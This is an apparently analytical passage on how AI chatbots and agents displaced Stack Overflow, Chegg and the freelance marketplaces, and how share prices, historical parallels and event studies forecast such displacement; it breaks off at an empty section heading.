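A straight-line trend, in which the site loses the same number of questions every year, gives about 58,000, but the actual number was 986. An observer in 2022 could have been certain that Stack Overflow was in decline and still have overestimated its future number of questions by a factor of almost 60 or almost 80, depending on how they drew the trend. Professional investors did no better. The technology group Prosus bought the company for $1.8 billion in June 2021, as PPC Land (2026) reports in a separate article, though part of that price was for its business customers.

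Other things besides AI changed after 2022, so the fall from 77,000 to 986 does not by itself prove that AI caused it. To separate AI's effect from the older trend, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly.

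The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Stack Overflow kept 70 percent of its posts and the other forums kept 90 percent. Stack Overflow's decline relative to them is then 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 22 percent, and anything that hurt all the forums equally drops out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues applied this idea to weekly posts, counting both questions and answers:

$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

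Here α accounts for the usual size of forum *p*, and λ for whatever affected every forum in week *t*. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change there. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means an average loss of 15 percent over the first six months. By the end of April 2023 the loss had reached about 25 percent.

For questions alone, the average loss was 10 percent, and the estimate was only marginally significant. But some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, which would make the measured effect too small. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore treat 25 percent as a lower bound.

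The pattern within the site is also good evidence that AI was responsible. Posts fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT's training data covered most. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent. Strict moderators or a hiring slump would not obviously explain that difference.

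### When the decline became visible

The extra decline began in late January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The counts were public, but the site was already shrinking, so a few weak weeks would have looked much like any others. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 14 July 2023), an early version of the same study, may have been the first public measurement. It put the average loss at 16 percent. From then on, an outsider had solid evidence that AI was drawing users away from Stack Overflow, more than three years before monthly questions fell below a thousand.

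That evidence still did not show how far activity on the site would fall. Weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but the decline then slowed, and there were still about 30,000 a week in May 2024, half as many as two years earlier. If questions had kept halving every two years from their 2022 level, there would have been about 26,000 questions in September 2026.

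Instead the decline sped up again. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports only 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 percent fewer than a year earlier, and attributes the drop to AI assistants built into code editors. This is plausible, since coding agents spread during 2025, but nobody has measured AI's share of the later fall. The forums used for comparison stopped being useful as controls once good models were available in Russia and China and could do mathematics.

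A drop in a forum's activity can also cause further decline. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought them less recognition once fewer people were reading. Fewer answers then give everyone else less reason to ask. A forecaster who left this out would have underestimated the fall, even knowing exactly how many programmers would prefer a chatbot.

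Stack Overflow misjudged the threat too. Within a week of ChatGPT's release it effectively banned answers written by the chatbot, so its immediate worry was too many posts rather than too few. In 2023 it predicted that generative AI would increase the number of developers, who would bring the site new questions and more users. It was right that there would be more developers, but they could ask chatbots their questions instead. According to Malo and colleagues, the code-hosting site GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024.

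### Chegg

Chegg sells college students subscriptions to step-by-step solutions for their coursework. Unlike Stack Overflow, it had no long decline in users that a forecaster could have extrapolated. In its last results before ChatGPT's release, Chegg (2022) reported 4.8 million subscribers, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Total revenue was down 4 percent, but the company was giving up its textbook business, and revenue from its services had grown.

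On Chegg's earnings call on 6 February 2023, an analyst asked whether ChatGPT was affecting new or returning subscribers. Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive, replied, "Nothing at all that is noticeable" (*CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call*). He expected Chegg to return to double-digit growth and said OpenAI could not afford to keep ChatGPT free. OpenAI had announced a $20 monthly subscription a few days earlier but kept a free version. Google's free spoken directions had surprised the makers of satellite navigation units in the same way.

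At least one outsider, the investment bank Piper Sandler, was more worried. Its analysts wrote that month that they saw "ChatGBT [sic] and other AI powered apps as a risk to Chegg's pricing model", according to Benzinga. The warning named a specific company but didn't say when the damage would come or how large it would be. Chegg's shares fell by as much as 23 percent the day after the call. But Business Insider notes that Chegg had also forecast revenue of $745 million to $760 million for 2023, when analysts expected $818 million, so the fall may have had little to do with AI.

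On 1 May the company changed its account. Chegg (2023) said that it had seen no noticeable effect from ChatGPT early in the year, but that student interest in ChatGPT had risen sharply since March and was now slowing growth in new customers. It stopped giving a forecast for the full year. The next day its shares fell 48.4 percent to close at $9.08, according to Publishers Weekly.

Revenue had so far fallen by only 7 percent, and for more than a year the share price looked like an overreaction. Chegg's *2023 Annual Report* gives revenue of $716.3 million, less than 7 percent below 2022 and only about 4 percent below the bottom of the February forecast. Rosensweig told an audience at Northeastern University, "We're not scared, we're enthusiastic." Comparing the same quarter each year shows how late most of the damage came:

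| Third quarter | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $164.7 million | −4% |
| 2023 | $157.9 million | −4% |
| 2024 | $136.6 million | −13% |
| 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% |
| 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |

Subscriptions help explain the delay. In May 2023 Chegg said that existing subscribers were still renewing at high rates and that the problem was signing up new ones. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers, loses 40 percent of its subscribers each year, and normally signs up 40 new ones to replace them. If a chatbot halves new sign-ups but doesn't change the rate at which subscribers leave, the company has 80 subscribers after one year and 68 after two. New sales halve immediately, but total subscriptions take several years to approach half their original number. An outsider watching revenue would therefore have seen the problem long after Chegg did.

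By the third quarter of 2026, Chegg's revenue was 72 percent below its level four years earlier. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) attributes the latest fall to weaker site traffic, which reduced subscriptions. Chegg could lose students this way even if they never chose a chatbot over it. In May 2024 Google began to put AI-written answers above its search results for American users, and Chegg sued the following February, saying that this kept students from reaching its pages. As with Tailwind, AI both did the task and reduced the traffic that brought in customers. Someone who predicted in 2022 that Chegg would lose business because students would ask chatbots for help would have been right about the company and the outcome but would have missed part of the cause.

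Chegg cut its costs almost as fast as its revenue fell. It announced 248 layoffs in May 2025, 22 percent of its staff, and another 388 that October, 45 percent of the remaining staff. Chegg (2025) expected its annual expenses to fall from $536 million in 2024 to less than $250 million in 2026. It now reports its job-skills and language courses separately from its other business, so that investors can follow the part it hopes will grow.

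Chegg was well informed about AI. It had used an earlier OpenAI model in its writing products, its chief executive had discussed AI with the head of OpenAI, and it had announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's technology before its share price collapsed. Like Kodak, it had the new technology but no way to earn as much from it as from its existing business.

### Freelance marketplaces

Fiverr and Upwork are websites where customers hire freelancers for jobs such as writing, design and programming. Malo and colleagues compare their results for the second quarter of 2026 with those of a year earlier:

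| | Fiverr | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | −21.9% | −4.1% |
| Sales | Marketplace revenue −15.5% | Value of services −3.6% |

Fiverr's management blamed AI for weaker demand and traffic in the work easiest to automate. Spending per buyer rose, which suggests that mostly small customers left. Someone who once paid $30 for a product description can now get one from a chatbot, while a company that needs a designer for three months probably still hires one. Upwork had a smaller decline, more AI-related work and a 12.3 percent rise in adjusted profit. These results are consistent with AI displacement, but company totals cannot establish it, because both marketplaces had grown fast during the pandemic and small businesses also cut spending on freelancers when money is tight.

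Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu came closer to isolating AI's effect in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025). They compared job advertisements on a large freelance platform for work that AI could automate, such as writing and coding, with advertisements for work that relied more on manual skills. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for automatable work fell by 21 percent relative to the others. Advertisements for image work fell by 17 percent after image-generating AI arrived. A weak economy would have reduced demand for both kinds of work, so the comparison removes much of its effect, but not all of it if customers cut writing first in any downturn.

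The disappearance of a freelance job advertisement does not show what the customer did instead. The customer may have used a chatbot, given the job to an employee with an AI assistant, or decided that nobody needed the text. The freelancer loses the work in all three cases, but a company trying to win the customer back would need to know which one happened.

The effect on freelance work was also measurable early. In August 2023, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou reported that freelance writers on Upwork were getting slightly fewer jobs and earning about 5 percent less a month than they would have without ChatGPT. An effect that small was little reason to expect that Fiverr would lose more than a fifth of its buyers in one year.

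### Building software instead of buying it

Business software is more complicated to replace, because a customer who cancels a subscription usually needs another program. In Malo and colleagues' comparison of building with buying, that program has to do only what the customer needs. A company that uses an expensive image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds can drop it without copying its other features.

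In a hypothetical case, a company pays $40,000 for a three-year software subscription. An agent could write a replacement for $5,000. Checking it would cost $8,000, moving the data $3,000, and running it $400 a month. The company also allows $5,000 for failures, based, for example, on a 10 percent chance of a $50,000 loss.

| Cost over three years | Original estimate | Running costs double | Running costs double, code is free |
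|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Checking | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Moving data | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Running | $14,400 | $28,800 | $28,800 |
| Expected failures | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$35,400** | **$49,800** | **$44,800** |
| Cheaper choice | Build | Buy | Buy |

Building is cheaper on the original estimate, but not if running costs exceed about $528 a month, or if the chance of the disaster is 20 percent instead of 10, which raises the total to $40,400. Writing the code accounts for only a seventh of the original total, so further progress in coding will not change the decision much unless agents also become better at checking and maintaining what they write. The length of the tasks that agents can complete, which has grown fast in METR's tests, is therefore a poor guide to when this customer will leave.

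The vendor could also respond with a 12 percent discount, which would bring the subscription down to $35,200 and make buying cheaper again. The vendor would then keep the customer but lose 12 percent of its revenue from that account, a loss that wouldn't show up in cancellations. Malo and colleagues expect that vendors may feel this sort of price pressure before they lose many sales.

Some companies do build their own tools. Lucid, a software company, evaluated commercial products for researching its customers' accounts and then made its own, called Archie. Malo and colleagues mention Archie as an illustration, noting that Lucid also describes usage costs, security work and doubts about who will maintain it.

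People are writing more substitutes for existing software. The share of new GitHub projects described by their developers as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 per 100,000 in the year to September 2026. One example is the Craft suite, a set of free substitutes for Photoshop, Excel, AutoCAD and nine other products. Its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. But the typical program is rated only 50 percent ready for real work in the project's own plans, and the suite's 4.1 million downloads include automatic updates, so they do not show how many people use it.

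The new alternatives are also concentrated where the cost comparison would suggest. All six candidate alternatives that Malo and colleagues found to Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder, dated from after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. So did four of the five for Smallpdf, which edits and converts documents. But a program that is easy to start can still be hard to maintain. In a small sample, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT, though the older ones had much more time to attract contributors.

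### What businesses have bought

The best national figures show no move away from purchased software. Packaged software's share of American private software investment rose from 46.3 percent in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms spent on building their own fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The remainder, custom software commissioned from contractors, fell from 39.7 to 37.1 percent. If AI displaced anyone by this measure, it was those contractors, though the figures don't show why their share fell.

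However, the statistics end in 2025 and could miss much of the software that firms build for themselves. The government values this software by what firms pay their developers, so a team that costs $1.5 million a year adds the same amount to the total whether it writes three programs or thirty. If agents let that team replace ten subscriptions without hiring anyone, measured in-house investment stays the same, and the change can show up only in software purchases. Even purchases may not fall if vendors raise prices for their remaining customers.

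Surveys about the decision itself give a different impression. The consulting firm McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and colleagues report that 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is changing what businesses buy.

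McKinsey's survey result is weak evidence about how much software organisations buy. Suppose 100 organisations would normally make 50 software purchases each. If 32 of them skip one purchase, total purchases fall by 32 out of 5,000, or 0.64 percent, which no national statistic would detect. If the same 32 each skipped 25 purchases, the survey result would be identical, but sales would fall by 16 percent. The survey also counted small features, and McKinsey did not check whether the homemade tools worked or were still in use a few months later.

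Developers gave a lower figure in a Stack Overflow survey. Of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor, while 77.3 percent wrote small scripts and 63.0 percent made internal tools for their team. Most of what they build therefore seems to be software that nobody would have bought. But the respondents chose to take part, and a developer may not know that their tool led the finance department to cancel a subscription. The two percentages come from different questions put to different people, so they do not contradict each other.

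| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US software investment | Packaged software up from 46.3% to 49.6%, 2022–2025 | Extra output from the same developers; anything after 2025 |
| McKinsey's survey of organisations | 32% had forgone a purchase | How many purchases, how much money, and whether the tools lasted |
| Stack Overflow's survey of developers | 18.6% of in-house builders were replacing a vendor | Developers who did not respond; cancellations they never heard of |
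| Installations by Mac users | Notion up tenfold, 2019–2026 | Paid seats; private tools; general AI assistants |

Employment shows the same pattern as investment. Software publishers had 652,900 American employees in August 2026, less than 2 percent below their November 2022 peak. Investors nevertheless marked down software shares heavily in early 2026. They may have been anticipating losses that do not yet appear in the figures, much as Chegg's shareholders did in May 2023. The McKinsey survey, published in August 2026, may be the earliest public sign that customers for business software as a whole were building instead of buying. No decline in total purchases had appeared by 2025.

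### Could anyone have told the markets apart?

Some online services that looked vulnerable have kept their customers. Duolingo sells language lessons to individuals, who could practise with a chatbot instead. Yet 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that its daily users rose by 29 percent in a year to 64.9 million and its revenue by 13.7 percent to $309 million. Revenue had grown about three times as fast a year earlier, so Duolingo may yet have trouble, but part of the slowdown comes from its decision to put user growth ahead of immediate sales.

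Coursera, which sells online courses, is harder to classify. According to *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026), its third-quarter revenue rose 94 percent to $377 million, but only because it had merged with its rival Udemy. The two companies' separate revenues for the same quarter of 2025 total about $390 million, so together they have probably shrunk slightly. Executives admitted that consumer demand was below their ambitions.

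| Market | Latest result | Earliest clear public sign of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Questions down 99% since 2022 | July 2023 |
| Chegg | Third-quarter revenue down 72% since 2022 | May 2023 |
| Fiverr | Buyers down 22% in a year | August 2023, for freelance writing |
| Upwork | Value of services down 4% in a year | August 2023, for freelance writing |
| Duolingo | Revenue up 14% in a year | None in its sales |
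| Packaged software | Larger share of investment in 2025 than in 2022 | August 2026, for forgone purchases |

An explanation for this pattern is easy to find in hindsight. A programmer with a question or a student with a problem due tomorrow wants an answer, and a chatbot gives one immediately for free. They can switch to it without asking a colleague's permission or leaving years of records behind. A company that replaces its payroll system has to move its data, retrain its staff and satisfy an auditor. Duolingo's customers want help to keep practising, which an answer does not provide.

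With so few cases, however, almost any set of outcomes will have a neat explanation. Two of the six markets in the table have collapsed. A feature that is unrelated to whether a market collapses, and is as likely to be present as absent, has a 1 in 32 chance of separating those two markets exactly from the other four. Someone who considers 20 such features, which is not many for six complicated businesses, has a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

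Part of the explanation has support in older research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of general-purpose technologies, from the 1990s, implies that adoption is easier to predict where customers don't have to wait for anyone else. The reasons for expecting payroll and accounting systems to survive are also old. Klotz describes a 2012 scheme from the research firm Gartner that separates stable "systems of record", such as core banking and personnel systems, from experimental programs that change quickly. Companies have usually bought the first kind because vendors can spread the cost of meeting regulations over many customers. Someone in 2022 could have used these ideas to predict that a free chatbot would hurt Stack Overflow well before it hurt a seller of accounting software.

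The same ideas would have predicted that AI would hurt Duolingo, since its users can also leave on their own at any time. To predict otherwise, a forecaster would have needed to know that products offering practice were safer than products offering answers, which was far from obvious in 2022. A chatbot could be the patient conversation partner that language learners lack. Early chatbots also often got facts and sums wrong, which seemed a good reason for students and programmers to stay with human experts.

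Both businesses that suffered most relied on that argument. In May 2023 Chegg cited its own research, in which 85 percent of students said they would prefer human experts to be involved in their study support. Stack Overflow called trust the main obstacle to AI's adoption, because only 42 percent of the developers it surveyed trusted the accuracy of AI tools. But 77 percent favoured the tools. People were willing to use answers they did not fully trust, perhaps because programmers can run code to see whether it works. A forecaster who relied on what customers said about accuracy would have been wrong about both companies.

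The explanation would be more credible if it also predicted what happens in markets whose outcome is still unknown. Among the 12 products that Malo and colleagues selected, one person can stop using QuillBot, Grammarly, Smallpdf or Screen Studio without involving anyone else, while Notion, Trello and Retool often hold a whole team's work. If the first four have not lost a much larger share of their paying customers than the other three by 2030, the rule that products are more vulnerable when customers can leave individually probably fit Stack Overflow and Chegg only by chance.

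## Share prices as forecasts of displacement

Sales figures show displacement only after customers have left. Share prices can move years earlier, because investors pay now for profits they expect a company to earn over decades. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, unlike most people who answer forecasting surveys. But very different beliefs about a company's future can produce the same share price.

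### What a price contains

In the simplest model of a share's value, a company pays a dividend of *D* next year and raises it at a rate *g* every year after that. If investors require a yearly return of *r*, the share is worth

$$V = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

A share that will pay $4 next year is worth $100 if *r* is 9 percent and *g* is 5 percent. If investors come to expect growth of only 3 percent, the value drops by a third, to about $67.

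Most of the $100 comes from the distant future. The fraction that comes from dividends more than *T* years away is

$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)^T$$

which is 69 percent for ten years and 47 percent for twenty. A share price is therefore mostly a long-range forecast, and a new doubt about the 2040s can outweigh a good set of results this year.

Now suppose that growth stays at 5 percent, but that each year there is a small chance *h* that a new technology destroys the company and shareholders lose everything. The value becomes approximately *D*/(*r* − *g* + *h*). With *h* at 2 percent, that is again $67. Two other changes of mind would have nearly the same effect:

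| What investors come to believe | New price |
|---|---|
| Dividends will grow by 3 percent a year instead of 5 | $67 |
| The company has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything | About $67 |
| Dividends will certainly stop in 29 years | $66 |
| Shares in general should return 11 percent a year instead of 9 | $67 |

Someone who saw only the new price could not tell which of these had happened, and they lead to very different conclusions about whether investors were right. A company with a 2 percent chance of ruin each year still has an 82 percent chance of surviving for ten years, so its good health a decade later hardly shows that the investors who marked down its shares were wrong.

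Economists can remove some of the ambiguity with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected without it. They estimate from earlier data how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If it tends to move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market falls 2 percent, they expect the share to fall 2.4 percent. If it falls 5 percent, the remaining fall of 2.6 percentage points is its abnormal return. This method removes most of the effect of interest rates, which move the whole market, but economists still cannot tell whether the abnormal return reflects slower expected growth or a risk of ruin.

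Bond prices could help show whether investors fear slow growth or bankruptcy. A lender receives the same interest whether the borrower grows by 5 percent or 3, but loses money if the borrower fails. If a company's shares fall by a third and its bonds hardly move, investors probably fear slow growth rather than bankruptcy before the bonds fall due.

### Gas shares and the electric lamp

In the 1870s British investors owned the gasworks of many cities at home and abroad, and considered them among the safest investments. Electric lamps already existed, but they were far too bright for a room, and engineers had struggled to divide the current among many small lamps. On 8 October 1878 *The Times* reported that Thomas Edison had solved this problem.

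*The Spectator* of 12 October reported that shares in many gas companies had dropped by between £3 and £17 each, and its news page put the fall at 5 to 10 percent in many cases. Some investors had sold before the article in *The Times* appeared. George Edward Gouraud, who was promoting Edison's inventions in London, mentioned a "panic in gas shares" a day before the article, in the *Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison, October 7th, 1878*.

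Investors were reacting to very little information. Edison had not explained his method, and he did not have a lamp that lasted more than a short time until late 1879. An American newspaper had reported that the new light would cost a twentieth as much as gas, but *The Spectator* could not trace the claim to a signed statement by Edison and did not believe it.

When Edison did have a working lamp, gas shares fell by another 5 to 10 percent. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, published in January 1880, called this much milder than the "mad scare" of 1878, although the magazine's own news page had reported the same range in 1878. Either some of the earlier falls were much larger, or the writer remembered the first panic as worse than it had been. Either way, investors do not seem to have reacted more strongly to a lamp that visitors could see than to an announcement without one.

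*The Spectator* was in some ways a better forecaster than the sellers. In 1878 it expected gas companies to use their capital to take over the new light, since "the capitalist is not often beaten", but most of them did not. In 1880, however, it pointed out that an electric lamp would not compete with gas for heating, and that directors who had never needed to find other uses for gas would now try to make it cheaper and sell it as a fuel.

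That is roughly what happened. Companies rented out gas cookers, and from about 1890 they installed coin-operated meters for households that could not manage a quarterly bill. Gas lighting also improved. The gas mantle, a small fabric hood that glows white in a flame, gave several times as much light from the same amount of gas and helped gas compete with electric lamps for decades. Only about one British home in eight had electricity in 1920, and about two in three had it by 1939. Gas still lit many British streets in the 1930s, and more than a thousand gas lamps remain in London today. The Gas Light and Coke Company, which began lighting London in 1812, stayed in business until the government nationalised the industry in 1949.

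The investors who sold gas shares in 1878 seem less foolish after some arithmetic. Suppose that a gas share paid a constant dividend and investors required a return of 5 percent a year. A 10 percent fall in price would then be correct if the dividends were certain to stop in 47 years, and a 5 percent fall if they were certain to stop in 61. Those dates are 1925 and 1939, about when British homes were changing to electric light. The match is partly luck, since the same falls would also fit a 5 to 10 percent chance of immediate ruin. But the arithmetic shows that the price change was reasonable for a company that could sell only light. Investors correctly expected electricity to replace gas lighting, but they wrongly assumed that a gas company without lighting would have no income.

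### The computer and the crash of 1973–74

Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the total value of the American stock market fell from 113 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974 and stayed there for ten years. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that it fell because investors foresaw the computer revolution and realised that the companies then on the market were not ready for it. The usual explanation is the oil crisis that began in October 1973.

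Good news about computers could make shares fall because most of the companies that would profit from computers were not yet on the stock market or did not exist. Microsoft first sold shares to the public in 1986, although Intel had done so in 1971. In Hobijn and Jovanovic's model, the value of established firms falls as soon as investors expect new equipment to make the old obsolete, even if that takes many years. According to Jovanovic, companies already listed in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

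The argument rests on three assumptions, set out in an earlier version, *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000): investors expected the revolution by early 1973, established firms resisted it, and the threat of takeover was too weak to make them change until the mid-1980s. The first is the hardest to believe. Jovanovic points out that Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and that within two years people could buy a small computer, though without a screen or keyboard. An investor could have known these facts and still been far from predicting that the chip would undermine General Motors or Sears.

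Jovanovic's best evidence is that shares fell most in industries that relied heavily on information technology, while industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. Service companies also did worse than many manufacturers. Households saved less after the crash despite their large losses on shares, which would make sense if they expected higher incomes later. Between 1974 and 1982, shares in small companies outperformed those in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, by a factor of nearly four. Jovanovic thinks this was probably because large firms resisted the new technology.

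The oil explanation also has a reasonable mechanism. *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* reports that real energy prices rose by 80 percent between 1973 and 1974, and that many economists since the early 1980s have concluded that this made much existing equipment too expensive to run. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, model firms that respond to expensive energy by adopting machines that use less of it, which lowers the value of the machines they already own. Jovanovic objects that oil was too small a part of most companies' costs to explain the crash, and that an oil shock should have hurt current profits more than later ones. The second objection is weaker against a model in which the damage to old machines is permanent. But if energy was the cause, it is hard to explain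 why shares in the heaviest users of oil did not fall further than the rest.

Both explanations involve displacement, since in each, new equipment makes old equipment less valuable. They differ on which equipment, so a forecaster who knew only that the market had halved could not have known whether to worry about mainframe computers or about lorries that used a lot of petrol.

In the simple model with *r* at 9 percent and *g* at 5, the 60 percent fall from 113 to 45 percent of GDP would require expected annual growth to drop by six points, to −1 percent. According to Jovanovic, companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2 percent of their share of the market to newer ones each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4 percent a year after 1974. If investors had foreseen that change perfectly and cut expected growth by the extra 1.2 points, prices would have fallen by about 23 percent. Companies listed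 between 1935 and 1973 may have lost ground faster, and share of the market is only a rough guide to dividends. But on these figures, the displacement that followed would justify well under half of the fall.

Hobijn and Jovanovic infer what investors believed from share prices. A 1973 letter or report in which a fund manager gave computers as the reason for selling would be much stronger evidence. Without one, they could be crediting investors with foresight because they know what happened next.

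Jovanovic also made a forecast of his own in June 2000. He wrote that if history repeated itself, the next major technology would arrive in 2040, and the existing prosperity should last until then. Technology shares had already started to fall, and the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, 18 years earlier than he had suggested. But he also predicted that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the ones that failed, and an investor who held Amazon along with a few dozen failed internet companies would have come out ahead.

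### What investors made of ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT is much easier to study than the 1970s because it happened on a known day. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared the stock returns of companies whose employees did work that AI could speed up with those of other companies.

To score the companies, they had an OpenAI model rate 19,265 work tasks by Eloundou and colleagues' method, then averaged the ratings for each occupation. Each company's score was the average for its occupations, weighted by how many of its staff worked in them, according to public career profiles. For example, a company with 60 percent of its staff in an occupation that scores 0.5, and the rest in one that scores 0.1, gets 0.34. The average for 2,518 listed companies was 0.35. IBM had the highest score among the largest American firms, and Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla were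 among the lowest.

*The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), a later version of their paper, found that shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth from 30 November to 14 December 2022. Over those 11 trading days the gap added up to almost 5 percentage points. It did not reverse afterwards, and it also appeared among companies in the same industry.

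However, two weeks is a short time, and large companies count for more in these portfolios. Tesla's shares fell by about 13 percent in those two weeks, while its chief executive was selling some of his shares. If Tesla made up a tenth of the low-exposure group, Tesla alone would account for more than 1 of the 5 percentage points. When Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted the 2023 results for other common influences on share prices, such as company size, the daily gap shrank to 0.3 percent.

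Finance and transport companies had negative returns overall, though within finance the more exposed firms did better than the rest. Among property and rental businesses, the more exposed firms did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new competitors might displace the existing firms there, but returns alone cannot show whether investors had this in mind.

Part of what investors seem to have expected soon happened. By August 2023, job advertisements had fallen 8 percent in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure, relative to others, and the more exposed companies had reported larger increases in profit. This fits the view that investors expected AI to save these companies money on staff. In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the researchers treats the share returns as a measure of how much investors expected companies to benefit, and separately examines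 whether the companies went on to use AI.

AI can lower a company's staff costs, but it may also reduce demand for the company's products if customers can use AI instead. After ChatGPT's release, publishing had the highest returns of the larger industry groups. That category includes software, and its biggest members were Microsoft, Salesforce and Intuit. In December 2022 investors therefore treated AI as good news for companies that sell software. They were also slow to see the threat to Chegg, whose shares lost almost half their value only in May 2023, when the company itself reported the problem.

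### The fall in software shares in 2026

Investors took a very different view three years later. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and on 30 January it added plugins for fields such as law, sales and finance. Reuters reported on 4 February that the software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $830 billion in market value since 28 January. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and owns the news agency, had fallen almost 16 percent in one day. Software shares reached a low in April, then rebounded to highs in October.

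Cowork does not explain the whole $830 billion loss. Microsoft lost about $357 billion in market value on 29 January, the day before the plugins came out, after its quarterly results disappointed investors, who were also worried about how much it was spending on data centres. A fall in an index that includes Microsoft can therefore reflect both fear that AI will replace software and doubt about whether AI will be profitable.

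*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examines how share prices moved when Anthropic drew attention, on 23 February, to its coding agent's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. IBM and several consulting firms earn money by maintaining such programs. From 23 to 25 February, the shares of eight of these vendors underperformed those of seven other software and infrastructure companies by 6.4 percent.

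Nearly all of that happened on the first day, since the vendors did only 0.9 percent worse from the 24th onwards. IBM fell about 13 percent, its steepest one-day fall since 2000. It was one of eight companies in the average, so it contributed about 1.6 of the 6.4 points, and the other seven fell by roughly 5 percent on average relative to the benchmark.

The result has several weaknesses, and Gong calls it exploratory. Gong focused on this date partly because it showed the clearest difference between the groups, so chance may have inflated the effect. The benchmark included Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, whose products investors also thought AI might replace, so the comparison could understate how far the vendors fell because of AI. Banks and insurers should have gained if their old programs became cheaper to replace, but they did 2.6 percent worse than the benchmark. Investors may have expected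 modernising to cost these companies money first, or may simply have sold anything connected with COBOL.

IBM appears in both studies. In 2022 its staff were more exposed to AI than those of any other large company, and the shares of companies like it gained. In 2026 IBM's shares had their worst day in 25 years because AI could perform a service it sold. The work that AI could do for IBM's employees overlapped with the work that customers paid IBM to do. A forecaster cannot tell from a score based on employees whether the resulting gain or loss will be larger.

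Researchers have begun to measure the risk to products directly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of the Cowork plugins. This measure is closer to displacement than an average over staff, because it is based on what customers buy. It also covers a threat that Kakhbod and colleagues' patent-based score would miss, since Anthropic was not a listed company when it launched the plugins. But a film-streaming service and a paraphrasing tool are both easy to deliver digitally, and the measure does not show whether an agent can replace either of them.

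Borri and colleagues used share prices to identify the exposed companies. They measured how each company's shares moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Companies whose shares rose more when agent use grew faster went on to advertise fewer jobs. An exposure one standard deviation higher predicted 2.1 percent slower growth in job advertisements over six months and 3.2 percent slower growth over nine.

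This is evidence that share prices contain information about what companies will do. Exposure scores for occupations, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, predicted little about the same companies' hiring. But the share-price finding concerns companies that investors expected to gain from agents, and a company can hire less while selling more. The estimate was close to zero for the group of industries that includes high technology, so it is little help with software companies.

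### Did investors learn too slowly?

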